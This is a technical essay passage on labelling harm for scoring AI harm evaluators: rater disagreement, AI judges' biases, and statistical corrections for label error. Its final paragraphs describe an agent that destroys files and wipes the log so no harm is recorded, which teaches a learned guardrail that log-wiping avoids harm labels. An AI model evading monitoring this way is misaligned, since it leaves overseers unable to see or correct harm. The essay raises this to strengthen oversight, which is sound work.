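Crowd raters may object to things the scorer does not want to count as harm. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 raters about 1,000 AI-generated images. The raters judged images more harmful when faces were distorted or the picture did not match the prompt. They also rated the images as more harmful to other people than to themselves, so "Is this harmful to you?" and "Would others find this harmful?" would produce different records.

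Specialists can notice harms that others miss, but they don't always agree. In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) tested three AI models on 175 prompts about disability. One prompt asked how a blind person can cook an egg, and a harmful answer would tell the user to touch the hot pan. Four labellers with personal experience of disability rated every prompt. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.63 for how harmful the prompt was and 0.43 to 0.56 for three measures of severity. They ranked the categories of harm in nearly the same order but used the scale differently, with median ratings from 2 to 4 out of 5. Each tended to give the highest ratings to harms close to their own experience.

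Two of the four then labelled each of the 525 responses as harmful or safe. Their mean kappa was only 0.31, and they disagreed on 143 responses (27%). Agreement was lowest for pity (kappa 0.09) and for erasure, which means ignoring a disability where it matters (0.18). It was highest for physical harm and stereotyping.

A fifth rater settled the 143 disputed responses and called 57 of them harmful, which gave an overall harm rate of 23.6%. The rate would have been 12.8% if that person had called all 143 safe, and 40% if they had called all of them harmful. The fifth rater knew how to test AI models for harm but had no personal experience of disability, and flagged fewer subtle harms than labellers who had that experience. The base rate in this record therefore depends heavily on one person's background. Two automated filters did much worse, catching only 1% and 2% of the responses that the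 labellers considered harmful.

Low agreement can also mean that the cases are hard. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) chose prompts that a set of classifiers had given a 35% to 65% chance of being harmful. Six university students labelled them, taking a median of 57 seconds per prompt. Kappa was 0.55 on the 225 prompts that more than one student labelled. This doesn't show that the students were more reliable than DisaBench's specialists, because the two groups answered different questions about cases with different base rates.

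### Adjudication committees

Clinical trials use a more elaborate procedure. When a doctor at a trial hospital reports a possible heart attack, for example, independent experts check the records without knowing which treatment the patient received. *When do we need clinical endpoint adjudication in clinical trials?* (Held, 2018) explains that this is meant to make results consistent and accurate, but that the high cost has divided opinion about whether trials need it.

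*Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* (Wandel, Desai and colleagues, 2024) covers seven trials with 46,691 patients, all sponsored by the drug company Novartis. Two experts independently reviewed each reported event. If they disagreed, a committee discussed the case, and its chair broke any tie. The committees confirmed 88% to 99% of reported deaths from cardiovascular causes, but only 62% to 88% of reported hospitalizations for heart failure.

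In one trial, patients whose first hospitalization the committee rejected later died about as often (36.4%) as those whose hospitalization it confirmed (36.7%), and far more often than those who had none (14.2%). Strict criteria can lead a committee to reject an event because documents are missing, even if the doctor was right. An AI company's committee could likewise reject a real harm because its logs are incomplete.

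Wandel and colleagues cite an estimate that adjudication costs more than £2,000 for each event the committee corrects. *Effects of the Endpoint Adjudication Process* reports that adjudication in one large diabetes trial probably cost more than a million dollars and had no discernible effect on the main findings.

Checking labels may still be worth the money for harm evaluators. A trial compares two groups of patients, so errors that are equally common in both largely cancel out, but calibration depends on the absolute number of harms. In one of the Novartis trials, the committee confirmed 61.6% of reported hospitalizations. If a forecaster's probabilities matched the doctors' reports and the scorer counted only confirmed events, the forecaster would seem to overstate the risk by about 60%.

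Committees are also not much help with questions of cause. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?*, a systematic review, describes a trial in which adjudicators and local doctors agreed on the cause of death 88% of the time (kappa 0.79). In another trial, they agreed only 54% of the time (weighted kappa 0.31) on how likely it was that the treatment had caused a serious medical event. Deciding whether the agent caused a loss is like judging whether the treatment caused the event, which is another reason to word the criteria around what a log can show.

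*Guarding with Judgment* (2026) describes a less laborious procedure for labeling AI safety data. Two people chose one of four actions for each case (allow, warn, review or refuse) and agreed on 85.5% of 27,819 cases. Adjudicators then reviewed only the 4,032 disagreements and 932 cases in which the two people agreed with each other but not with an AI model, about 18% of the total. Those 932 cases are worth reviewing because both people may have made the same mistake.

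### AI judges

An AI judge can label thousands of cases a day, usually for cents or less per case. It can also agree with people as well as people agree with one another. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), kappa for calling a response unsafe was 0.74 between AI judges and people, and 0.68 between people. *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* reports that a specialized model outperformed human adjudicators at identifying deaths, hospitalizations and medication use.

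AI judges also disagree with one another. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had five models label responses about drugs and weapons from BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset. Pairs of models gave conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of the responses. The strongest of the five was GPT-4o, so current models may well agree more often.

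*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists several known biases in AI judges. A judge's preference between two answers can depend on their order, and judges may favor longer answers, a particular style, or the output of related models. Favoring related models is especially worrying if one model is both evaluator and judge, because it may make the same mistake in both roles, and the evaluator would then get a good score for it.

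A high rate of agreement can hide errors that mostly go in one direction. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini agreed with human labels on 186 of 200 responses, but in 13 of the 14 disagreements it labeled an unsafe response safe. Other models err in the opposite direction, so the scorer should check misses and false alarms separately.

AI judges may also ignore the definition they are supposed to apply. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges altered safety policies. One policy classified any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. On a set of prompts in four languages, more than 15% of the verdicts should have changed under the altered policies, but the judges changed an average of 5%. They were also about as accurate with no definition as with the standard one, which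 suggests they mostly relied on ideas of safety from their training.

The judges followed the altered policies much better, changing more than twice as many verdicts, when the researchers removed the word "safety" and asked them to sort the same prompts into classes 1 and 2. A company with its own definition of harm should try neutral labels like these. It should also test its judge on cases where that definition departs from the usual one, because the judge could get ordinary cases right without using the company's definition.

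The table compares the options, though the figures come from different tasks.

| Labeller | Cost | Consistency | Known biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd raters | About $2 for ten one-minute labels | 73% of individual labels on responses matched the dataset's | Image quality, wording of the question |
| Specialists | About $75 for a 90-minute review at $50 an hour | Kappa of 0.31 on disability harms | More sensitive to harms close to their own experience |
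| Adjudication committees | Over £2,000 per corrected event | 88% agreement with local doctors on cause of death, 54% on whether treatment caused an event | Rejecting real events with poor records |
| AI judges | Usually cents or less per case | 10% to 20% conflicting labels between older models | Order, length and style of answers, related models, definitions from training |

For most records of an agent's actions, it seems sensible to have two AI judges from different developers label them all, and to have people label a random sample plus the cases where the judges disagree. Specialists are worth their cost for harms that both the AI judges and non-specialists are likely to miss.

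### Careless error, unclear instructions and differing values

Labellers may disagree because someone misunderstood or misapplied the task, because the instructions are ambiguous, or because people have different values. Oesterling and colleagues point out that the remedies differ. Better training helps prevent mistakes, and clearer instructions help prevent ambiguity, but when values conflict, someone has to decide whose view should count.

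They looked for all three causes in a set of 350 chatbot conversations, all labelled by the same 123 people. For each person, they fitted a short list of rules that predicted the person's labels from what the conversation contained, such as a follow-up question from the chatbot. They then compared these rules with ones fitted to safety experts' labels.

The comparison showed that some people had mistakenly judged the whole conversation instead of just the chatbot's reply, so a harmless reply counted as unsafe if the user had said something vile. A scorer can catch other mistakes with simpler checks, such as mixing in cases with an obvious answer and showing each labeller some cases twice. Someone who labels the same case differently a week later is probably being careless. The obvious cases are also needed because a labeller who consistently misreads the task will pass the repeat test.

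Ambiguous instructions produce disagreement concentrated in one type of case. For example, some labellers marked a reply as unsafe if the chatbot changed the subject instead of objecting to what the user had said. The experts considered such replies safe, but the instructions were unclear on this point. A natural way to test whether the wording caused the disagreement is to add a ruling on such replies and have people label similar cases again. If they now agree, the wording was at least part of the problem.

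Differences in values are consistent within a person, persist when the instructions are clear, and sometimes correlate with group membership. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot replied kindly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this response unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues warn against reading such patterns as causal or using them to predict an individual's views.

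Kim and colleagues infer a conflict of values from the DisaBench results because labelers given the same instructions agreed about physical harm but disagreed about pity. This pattern suggests a conflict of values but doesn't establish one, since instructions can be clear about physical harm and vague about pity.

Ambiguity is often hard to separate from a conflict of values, because a new ruling can hide the conflict. Labellers who learn that changing the subject counts as safe will enter "safe", whatever they think of it. A scorer can therefore ask labellers both what the rule implies and whether they personally consider the reply harmful. Suppose labellers disagree on 100 cases. On a second look, they agree on 20. After the rule is rewritten, they agree on what it implies in another 60, but in 25 of those they still disagree about whether the reply was harmful. The rewrite therefore settled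 the label in all 60 cases but cleared up a misunderstanding in only 35.

### The case for one written standard

Supporters of a single standard would use the written rule to label those 25 cases too. An evaluator needs a clear outcome to predict, and a label that depends on who was on shift is a poor target. People can also inspect a written rule and argue for changing it if they dislike it.

Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, define each type of harm in a document with required elements, decision steps, exceptions and worked examples. The harassment document runs to more than 300 lines. Several AI models apply the document to real conversations, and where they disagree, a person reviews a proposed ruling to resolve the disagreement. Berlin and Swanda work for Cisco's AI security business, which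 needs consistent labels for its products.

They tested three of these documents on 392 conversations from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Three people and three AI models (GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) read the same documents and judged whether each conversation showed an attempt to cause or obtain harm. The table gives the share of conversations on which the three labels were not unanimous.

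| Type of harm | Three people | Three AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Nonviolent crime | 30.1% | 8.4% |
| Hate speech | 2.3% | 1.4% |

The gap for harassment is about two conversations. The gap for nonviolent crime is large, partly because people filed conversations under a neighboring category, such as financial harm, and did not also mark them as nonviolent crime. A form that asked a separate yes-or-no question for each category might have prevented some of this. Berlin and Swanda think the deeper problem is that people cannot keep such long definitions in mind and fall back on intuition.

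The AI models agreed more when they had a more detailed definition. On real ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.4 Mini and Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing intent in 22.9 of 1,000 cases with a one-paragraph definition and in 0.4 with the full document.

This seems to conflict with Alloula and colleagues' finding that judges barely respond to definitions. The most likely explanation is that the Cisco documents mostly refine the ordinary meaning of harassment or crime, while the altered policies contradicted ordinary ideas of safety. A long document may therefore work well unless a company defines harm in an unusual way.

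Even with the full documents, the strongest models still had 191 disagreements. The researchers checked some of these by hand. In most of the ones they checked, each model had relied on a different provision of the same document, and a person could choose between the provisions only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user. Adding more rules may therefore not resolve such disagreements.

The more basic objection is that labellers can agree with each other and still be wrong. If the document doesn't list pity as a harm, every labeller will agree that a pitying response is harmless, and no agreement statistic will show that disabled users object to it.

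### The case for predicting the spread

The opposing view is that an evaluator should predict how judgments will divide. A majority vote gives a 51-to-49 split the same label as a unanimous judgment. It can also discard the objections of a small group, even if that group is the one affected.

*DICES Dataset* (2023) introduced a collection of safety ratings designed to preserve differences among raters. *SimBench* (2025) describes the larger part of that dataset, in which 173 people in the United States and India rated 990 chatbot conversations, with an average of 72 answers per question. Jury learning, a method from Gordon and colleagues, predicts how individual labellers would vote and lets the system's user choose which labellers make up the jury.

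Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, showed that scoring against majority labels can make an evaluator look badly calibrated even when it perfectly predicts how labellers split. Suppose 75% of labellers say "harm" in each of 100 cases, and an evaluator reports 75% every time. Its estimates match the labellers exactly, but the majority label is "harm" in all 100 cases, so the estimates appear 25 points too low.

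An error of the same size appears in real data. About 1,500 pairs of sentences each had 100 human judgments on whether one sentence followed from the other. A predictor that reported the exact share of judgments for each answer had a calibration error of 0.25 against the majority labels, compared with 0.14 for an ordinary language model. Adjusting the language model's confidence reduced its calibration error to 0.03, but its average distance from the human shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

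For a yes-or-no label, Baan and colleagues recommend scoring |p − q|, the distance between the estimated probability of harm, p, and the share of labellers who say "harm", q. They call this a proper scoring rule, but with only a few labellers per case it can favour an inaccurate estimate, as |p − H| does. If 10% of people would object to a response and three people label it, an estimate of 0% gets the best expected score. Squaring the distance makes 10% the best estimate. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) compares estimates with the spread of labels using the Brier and logarithmic scores, and also uses a calibration measure based on a randomly drawn label.

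Other researchers train models on the spread of labels. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that this spread is the correct target whenever people systematically disagree. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), which used 9,553 online comments with five severity labels each, a model trained this way had better Brier and logarithmic scores than the models it was compared with. Five labels give only a rough estimate of the spread for a single comment. If 30% of people would object, the standard error of the estimated share is about 20 percentage points with five labellers and 5 points with 72.

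Even if an evaluator predicts the spread of labels, whoever chooses the labellers influences whose standard it uses. If 20% of one group and 60% of another object to a reply, the share who object is 40% in an evenly mixed pool and 28% in a pool with four times as many people from the first group. The spread also includes mistakes. If labellers wrongly flag 3% of harmless actions, an evaluator that predicts their labels perfectly will give every harmless action a 3% probability of harm, which may be higher than the true risk of many dangerous ones.

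A single written standard seems better for events such as a deleted file or a lost payment, where disagreement between labellers is mostly error. The spread of labels is more useful for insults, stereotypes and pity, where people's reactions are a large part of the harm. In either case, it makes sense to store every labeller's vote, since a scorer can work out the majority from the votes and storing only the majority would lose them.

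### Scoring against the share who object

Suppose the scorer picks one labeller at random and uses that person's label. The label is then "harm" with probability q, so the expected Brier score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q),

the same formula as for an uncertain harm event, with the share of labellers in place of the probability of harm. The evaluator does best by reporting p = q. Majority labels reward something else, as the scores for a case in which 30 of 100 labellers say "harm" demonstrate.

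| Stated probability | Expected score against a random labeller | Score against the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2725 | 0.0025 |
| 30% | 0.2100 | 0.0900 |
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

If 30% of labellers call an outcome harmful, an evaluator that reports a 30% probability of harm matches them, but it scores much worse than one that reports 5% if the scorer uses the majority label.

One randomly chosen labeller per case, instead of 100, is enough to compare two evaluators if there are enough cases. The term q(1 − q) is the same for both evaluators, so it drops out of the difference between their scores, and a single label per case gives the right difference on average.

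The q(1 − q) term limits how good a score can be. Two randomly chosen labellers disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), so the average unavoidable penalty is half their rate of disagreement. In DisaBench, pairs of labellers disagreed on 27.2% of responses, which makes the penalty about 0.136. Individual labellers called 26.4% of responses harmful, so an evaluator that always answered 26.4% would have an expected Brier score of 0.194. Even an evaluator that gave the exact q for every response would therefore have an expected Brier skill score of only about 0.30 (1 − 0.136/0.194).

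This best possible skill is almost the same as DisaBench's mean kappa of 0.31 because it is also an agreement coefficient when the labellers are random draws from one pool. In that case, the penalty is half of D_o and the constant evaluator's score is half of D_e, so the best possible skill is 1 − D_o/D_e, which is alpha. A scorer who finds an alpha of 0.3 should not expect any evaluator to reach a skill of 0.5 against individual labels.

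q is the chance that a labeller objects, not the chance that harm occurs. Suppose a chatbot politely assures a user that two medicines are safe together, when taking both would put 20% of people in hospital. If only 5% of crowd raters know this and object, q is 5%. A crude joke might have a q of 80% and cause no injury. A guardrail that blocked anything with a q above 10% would block the joke and allow the medical advice.

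Even when experts agree, q can differ from the probability of harm. If ten engineers all think a command has a 30% chance of destroying data, and their instructions are to flag anything above 10%, all ten will flag it and q will be 100%. An evaluator that correctly reports a 30% chance of data loss then gets a score of 0.49 against their labels.

q equals the probability of harm for a random reader in the narrow case where the harm event is that a reader takes offense, the labellers are a random sample of the reply's readers, and they report their own reactions honestly. For an injury or a financial loss, the labellers have to look at what happened after the reply.

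## What label errors do to calibration and scores

Labellers who look at what happened after an action still make mistakes. A customer may never report a loss, or a reviewer may blame the agent for an outage that a power cut caused. These mistakes differ from disagreements over an ambiguous rule or over values. The discussion below assumes that every case has a right answer and that the label is sometimes wrong.

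### The recorded rate of harm

Let p be the true probability of harm and a the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that get the label "harm". From here on, b is the miss rate, the share of harmful cases that get the label "harmless". A recorded harm is either a real one that the labeller caught or a harmless case that the labeller flagged, so the recorded rate r is

r = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p)

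= a + (1 − a − b)p.

Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, 1% of which do harm, and the labellers wrongly mark 2% of the harmless actions as harmful and miss 20% of the harmful ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "harm" | 800 | 1,980 | 2,780 |
| Labelled "harmless" | 200 | 97,020 | 97,220 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The labels are right for almost 98% of the actions, yet the recorded rate of harm is 2.78% and 71% of the recorded harms never happened. Harmless actions outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1, so even a small false-alarm rate produces more false records of harm than there are real harms. An evaluator that correctly gives every action a 1% chance of harm will seem to understate the risk almost threefold.

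The distortion changes direction as the risk rises.

| True probability | Recorded rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 1% | 2.78% |
| 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 41% |
| 100% | 80% |

The two columns agree only at a/(a + b), which is 9.1% here. A perfectly calibrated evaluator seems to understate risks below that point and overstate them above it, so anyone who trusts the labels will call it overconfident. Weather forecasters see the same effect with noisy instruments. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (Bessac and Naveau, 2021) shows that a perfect forecast looks too narrow when measurement error spreads out the observations.

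Recalibrating the evaluator to these labels makes its estimates worse. The recalibrated evaluator will never output a risk below 2% or above 80%, so a guardrail that blocks any action with a risk above 1% will block every action.

Scores reward the same mistake. The table gives Brier scores (lower is better) against the truth and against the labels.

| Evaluator | Against the truth | Against the labels |
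|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0273 |
| Always 2.78% | 0.0102 | 0.0270 |
| 100% for harmful actions, 0% for the rest | 0 | 0.0218 |
| 80% for harmful actions, 2% for the rest | 0.0008 | 0.0210 |

In each pair, the evaluator that has learned the labellers' errors scores better against the labels than the one that is right about harm. The third evaluator predicts every true outcome correctly, with a skill score of 1 against the truth but only 0.19 against the labels.

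Ferro (2017) states in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* that proper scoring rules favor good forecasts of the observations, which can mean worse forecasts of the truth. He adds that scores vary with the quality of the observations and so can hide real changes in a forecaster's performance. If better training cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to 1%, the score of the evaluator that always forecasts 1% would improve from 0.0273 to 0.0176, even though its forecasts would not change.

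### Recovering the true rate

If a and b are known, the formula for the recorded rate can be turned around:

p = (r − a)/(1 − a − b).

In the example, (2.78% − 2%)/0.78 = 1%. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to the verdicts of AI judges.

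The formula fails when a + b = 1, because a labeller is then equally likely to write "harm" whether or not harm occurred, and the labels contain no information. It also requires error rates that hold for the cases being corrected. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured an AI judge's error rates on 164 pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers and used them to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. The 164 pairs included none in which both comments came from human reviewers. The paper calls the assumption that the error rates also apply to such pairs plausible but untested.

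The formula also cannot recover harms from a record that contains none. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge that caught only about one in five of the known failure patterns in customer-transaction agents and flagged nothing in one batch. With r = 0 and no false alarms, the corrected rate is zero whatever the miss rate, so we can learn almost nothing about how often the agent fails from an empty record produced by a judge like this.

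### One percentage point of doubt about false alarms

The most serious difficulty is that nobody knows a and b exactly, and at low base rates the formula's result depends heavily on a, the false-alarm rate. The results below use the same recorded rate of 2.78% but assume different false-alarm rates.

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Corrected rate of harm |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.25% |
| 1.5% | 1.63% |
| 2% | 1.00% |
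| 2.5% | 0.36% |
| 3% | −0.29% |

An error of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate a can more than double the estimate or make it negative. The miss rate matters much less. Assuming 10% or 30% instead of 20% changes the estimate only to 0.89% or 1.15%. Errors in a also matter less for common harms. If the true rate of harm were 30%, assuming a false-alarm rate of 1% or 3% would give an estimate of 31% or 29%.

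Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) give a medical example with real data in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. Of 225 pregnant women in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and gave a false positive for 1 of 32 uninfected women. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the estimate is compatible with almost no infections or with well above 5%.

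About 80% of that variance comes from the 32 uninfected women in the validation study. The corrected rate would have been 5.7% if the test had wrongly flagged none of them, and −1.0% if it had wrongly flagged two. The sample of infected women was seven times as large but contributed almost nothing to the uncertainty. People who check harm labels may likewise be tempted to sample many more confirmed harms than routine actions, because confirmed harms are more interesting to study.

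The same problem caused a public dispute early in the Covid pandemic. A Stanford team tested residents of Santa Clara County, California, for signs of past infection, and 1.5% were positive. The team's 95% interval for the infection rate was 0.7% to 1.8%. *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020) widened it to 0.3% to 2.4%, mostly by allowing the test's error rates to vary between laboratories. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* reports a reanalysis that put the test's false-positive rate between 0.2% and 1.2%. False positives could therefore account for between about an eighth and four fifths of the positive results.

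Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, criticize the usual practice of treating error rates as certain. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, instead put a probability distribution on the error rates and carry it through to the result. This avoids negative harm rates and gives an interval that reflects uncertainty in the error rates, though for a rare harm that interval may be too wide to tell whether an evaluator is calibrated.

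### Correcting the score

A corrected rate shows whether an evaluator's average forecast is about right. Comparing evaluators case by case requires a corrected score. Write S₁ for the penalty that a forecast would get if harm occurred and S₀ for the penalty if it did not. The scorer replaces them with

[(1 − a)S₁ − bS₀]/(1 − a − b) for a case labelled "harm", and

[(1 − b)S₀ − aS₁]/(1 − a − b) for a case labelled "harmless".

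If harm did occur, the label is "harm" with probability 1 − b and "harmless" with probability b. If we weight the two lines by these probabilities and add them, the S₀ terms cancel, leaving S₁. The same calculation for a harmless case leaves S₀. So on average, the evaluator gets the score it would have got using the true outcome.

Three groups of researchers reached this formula while working on different problems. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, wanted to train classifiers on faulty data, and on one artificial dataset their methods stayed above 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels wrong. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, wanted to give forecasters a reason to be honest when the true outcome is unavailable. They proved that the corrected score is strictly proper if the original score is. Ferro wanted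 to compare weather forecasts, including forecasts of tornadoes and ice on aircraft. He required the corrected score to average to the true score whatever the true outcome is, and only one formula does that when there are two possible labels and two possible outcomes.

Applied to the two constant evaluators above, it restores the right order.

| Evaluator | Penalty if labelled "harm" | Penalty if labelled "harmless" | Expected average |
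|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 1.231 | −0.0250 | 0.0099 |
| Always 2.78% | 1.187 | −0.0234 | 0.0102 |

The negative penalties look odd, but they compensate for the false alarms among the recorded harms.

The correction makes scores noisier. Each label moves the score 1/(1 − a − b) times as much as before, or 1.28 times in the example, and the extra recorded harms add more noise. For the evaluator that always estimates 1%, the scorer needs about 4.5 times as many cases as with an error-free record to get the same precision. With a false-alarm rate of 30% and a miss rate of 40%, each label would move the score 3.3 times as much.

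Natarajan and colleagues prove their result for bounded penalties, a restriction that matters for rare harms. The logarithmic penalty S₁ grows without limit as a forecast approaches 0%. The second line of the formula subtracts a multiple of S₁, so an evaluator that forecasts 0% for a case labelled "harmless" would get an infinitely good score. The corrected Brier score stays finite. Anyone who prefers the logarithmic score for rare harms should set a minimum forecast before using the correction.

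Bessac and Naveau propose a different correction, which replaces the unknown score with its expected value given the label. The resulting score varies less, but calculating it requires knowing how common each true outcome is as well as how often the labels are wrong. This is hard to satisfy when scoring harm evaluators, because the chance of harm differs from case to case. In the example, 29% of the actions labelled "harm" and 0.2% of those labelled "harmless" caused harm. If the scorer used these two figures for every action, the report with the best expected score for an action with a true risk of 40% would be 9.7%, and accurate evaluators would score worse than those that understated the risk.

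A developer who has already trained a model on raw labels can correct its output instead. If the model has learned the recorded rates accurately, the Rogan-Gladen formula converts its estimate of 2.78% to a true risk of 1%. Equivalently, a guardrail meant to block true risks above 1% can apply a threshold of 2.78% to the model's uncorrected estimates.

### Repeated labels and shared errors

One way to reduce label errors is to have three people label each action and take the majority. If their errors are independent, the false-alarm rate drops from 2% to 0.12%, because at least two of the three must be wrong about the same harmless action. The miss rate falls only from 20% to 10.4%. The recorded harm rate becomes 1.01%, almost exactly the true rate, but about 12% of the recorded harms are false.

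Now suppose that 1% of harmless actions look so alarming that every labeller flags them, perhaps because the log is full of warnings. Each labeller still has a false-alarm rate of 2%, and the remaining false alarms are independent. The majority of three now records harm in 1.92% of cases, and more than half of those records are false. The majority of a thousand labellers would still record a rate of about 2%, because adding labellers doesn't remove an error they all make. AI judges from the same developer, or trained on similar data, are especially likely to share such errors.

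Independence matters just as much for a clever method by which Liu and Chen estimate the error rates without any checked answers. It uses three numbers: how often one labeller says "harm", how often two both say it, and how often all three do. With independent errors these are

r = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a,

r₂ = p(1 − b)² + (1 − p)a²,

r₃ = p(1 − b)³ + (1 − p)a³.

The three equations determine the three unknowns if we know whether harm is the rarer outcome. We need to know this because accurate labellers and labellers who reverse every answer could produce the same data. In the running example, each labeller flags 2,780 of the 100,000 actions, any two both flag 680, and all three flag 513. Solving the equations with these counts gives p = 1%, a = 2% and b = 20%.

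If the labellers all wrongly flag the same alarming 1% of cases, any two both flag 1,640 actions and all three flag 1,502. The equations still have a solution, p = 1.9%, a = 1.0% and b = 7.8%, but it is wrong, and the error can't be detected from the three numbers. The method counts shared false alarms as real harms, so it nearly doubles the estimated harm rate and makes the labellers look more accurate than they are.

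When Liu and Chen tried the method on a large forecasting competition, it approximated participants' true Brier scores well. *Replication Markets* (2020) adopted it for questions that would never resolve. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) explains that the stand-in for the truth comes from the participants' own predictions. This seems risky for harm evaluators, because if several AI models miss the same danger, each will score well for agreeing with the others.

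### Errors that depend on the case

The corrections so far use one false-alarm rate and one miss rate for all actions. Suppose half of an agent's actions delete files and half make payments. Deletions look frightening in a log, so labellers wrongly flag 3.5% of the harmless ones, compared with 0.5% of the harmless payments. They miss 20% of the harms from each type of action.

| | Deletions | Payments | All actions |
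|---|---|---|---|
| True rate of harm | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Recorded rate | 3.9% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Corrected with the average error rates (2% and 20%) | 2.4% | −0.4% | 1.0% |

The correction gives the right total but the wrong figures for payments and deletions. Payments are three times as dangerous as deletions, but only deletions appear dangerous in the corrected record. An evaluator that overestimates the danger of deletions, as the labellers do, would score better than an accurate one even after the correction. Measuring the error rates separately for each type of action would fix this, but it requires more checking.

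The same mistake can distort comparisons between two AI systems. Suppose two agents both do harm in 1% of actions, but the second writes messier logs, which raises the labellers' false-alarm rate for it from 2% to 3%. Its recorded harm rate is then 3.77%. A scorer who corrects both records using the labellers' error rates for the first agent will conclude that the second does harm in 2.3% of actions.

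In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found errors of this kind when AI judges marked two models' answers to exam questions. He summarizes a judge's quality by J = 1 − a − b, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. In one comparison, a shared correction ranked the weaker model first with high confidence. Any difference between a judge's error rates on the two models is multiplied by 1/J in the comparison, so a poor judge greatly magnifies it. In simulations where this difference was large enough, the shared correction gave worse results than no correction. Fiedler advises measuring J separately for each system before sharing anything between them.

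### Designing a checked subsample

Every correction depends on a set of cases whose true outcomes someone has established. The scorer can use those cases more directly to correct the record, without assuming that error rates are constant.

Take the 100,000 actions again, and suppose there is enough money to investigate 2,000 of them thoroughly. The best division is roughly 440 of the 2,780 recorded harms and 1,560 of the 97,220 actions labelled "harmless", with a random choice within each group. Suppose the investigators confirm 127 of the first group and discover 3 harms in the second. The estimated number of harms is

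2,780 × 127/440 + 97,220 × 3/1,560 ≈ 802 + 187 = 989,

or about 1%, with a standard error of about 0.13 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 6,200 investigations to be as precise. Measuring the false-alarm rate on other cases and using the Rogan-Gladen formula would take around 20,000 known harmless cases.

The same investigations, suitably weighted, can also be used to score the evaluators. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a related estimator, which starts from the judge's labels and adds the average correction found in the checked sample. In Fiedler's simulations, a method of this type performed much better than the Rogan-Gladen formula when the judge was inaccurate.

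Rafe and Das studied police crash reports, whose tick boxes often miss a factor that was present but seldom record one that was absent. The model Jev scored considerably worse against the boxes than against the judgments of people who had read the officers' written accounts, with a median gap in kappa of 0.26. Rafe and Das drew the reports for this check by a stated sampling design and had people judge them blind. Recalibrating Jev on the resulting 2,416 judgments cut its calibration error by a factor of 3.3. But the readers were judging what the officer had written, so their labels could not reveal a factor that the officer had missed.

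The investigators' own errors can also distort the estimate. If they wrongly find harm in just 0.5% of the actions labelled "harmless", the estimate rises from 1% to about 1.5%, because that group is large. Among 1,560 such actions, they would report about 11 harms, 8 of them false. A second team could re-examine all 11 in a day or two to catch the false ones.

The investigators should not see the original label or the evaluators' forecasts, since either could sway them. The sample should cover each type of action and each AI system that the scorer wants to compare, and a new one is needed whenever the labellers, their instructions or the monitoring change. Oversampling actions on which the evaluators strongly disagree also helps, as long as the scorer adjusts the weights, because those cases provide the most evidence about which evaluator is better.

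### "Harm occurred" and "harm was recorded"

Investigators can check a sample only if some trace of the harm survives. An AI system that learns about harm from a record faces a deeper version of this problem, which Bengio and colleagues describe in their 2024 paper on guardrails. A 1 in the data could mean either that harm occurred or that someone recorded harm, and these two theories predict the same data as long as the recording process works. A system that starts by giving them probabilities of 60% and 40% will still give them those probabilities after a million accurate labels.

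When harm goes unrecorded, the data favor the wrong theory. Suppose an agent destroys a customer's files along with the log that would have shown it, and the outcome is labeled "harmless". If the first theory gave that label a 1% chance and the second gave it 99%, the first theory's share of the probability drops from 60% to 1.5%. The system has learned that wiping the log prevents a "harm" label, and a guardrail that relied on the system would let an agent destroy files and wipe the log again.

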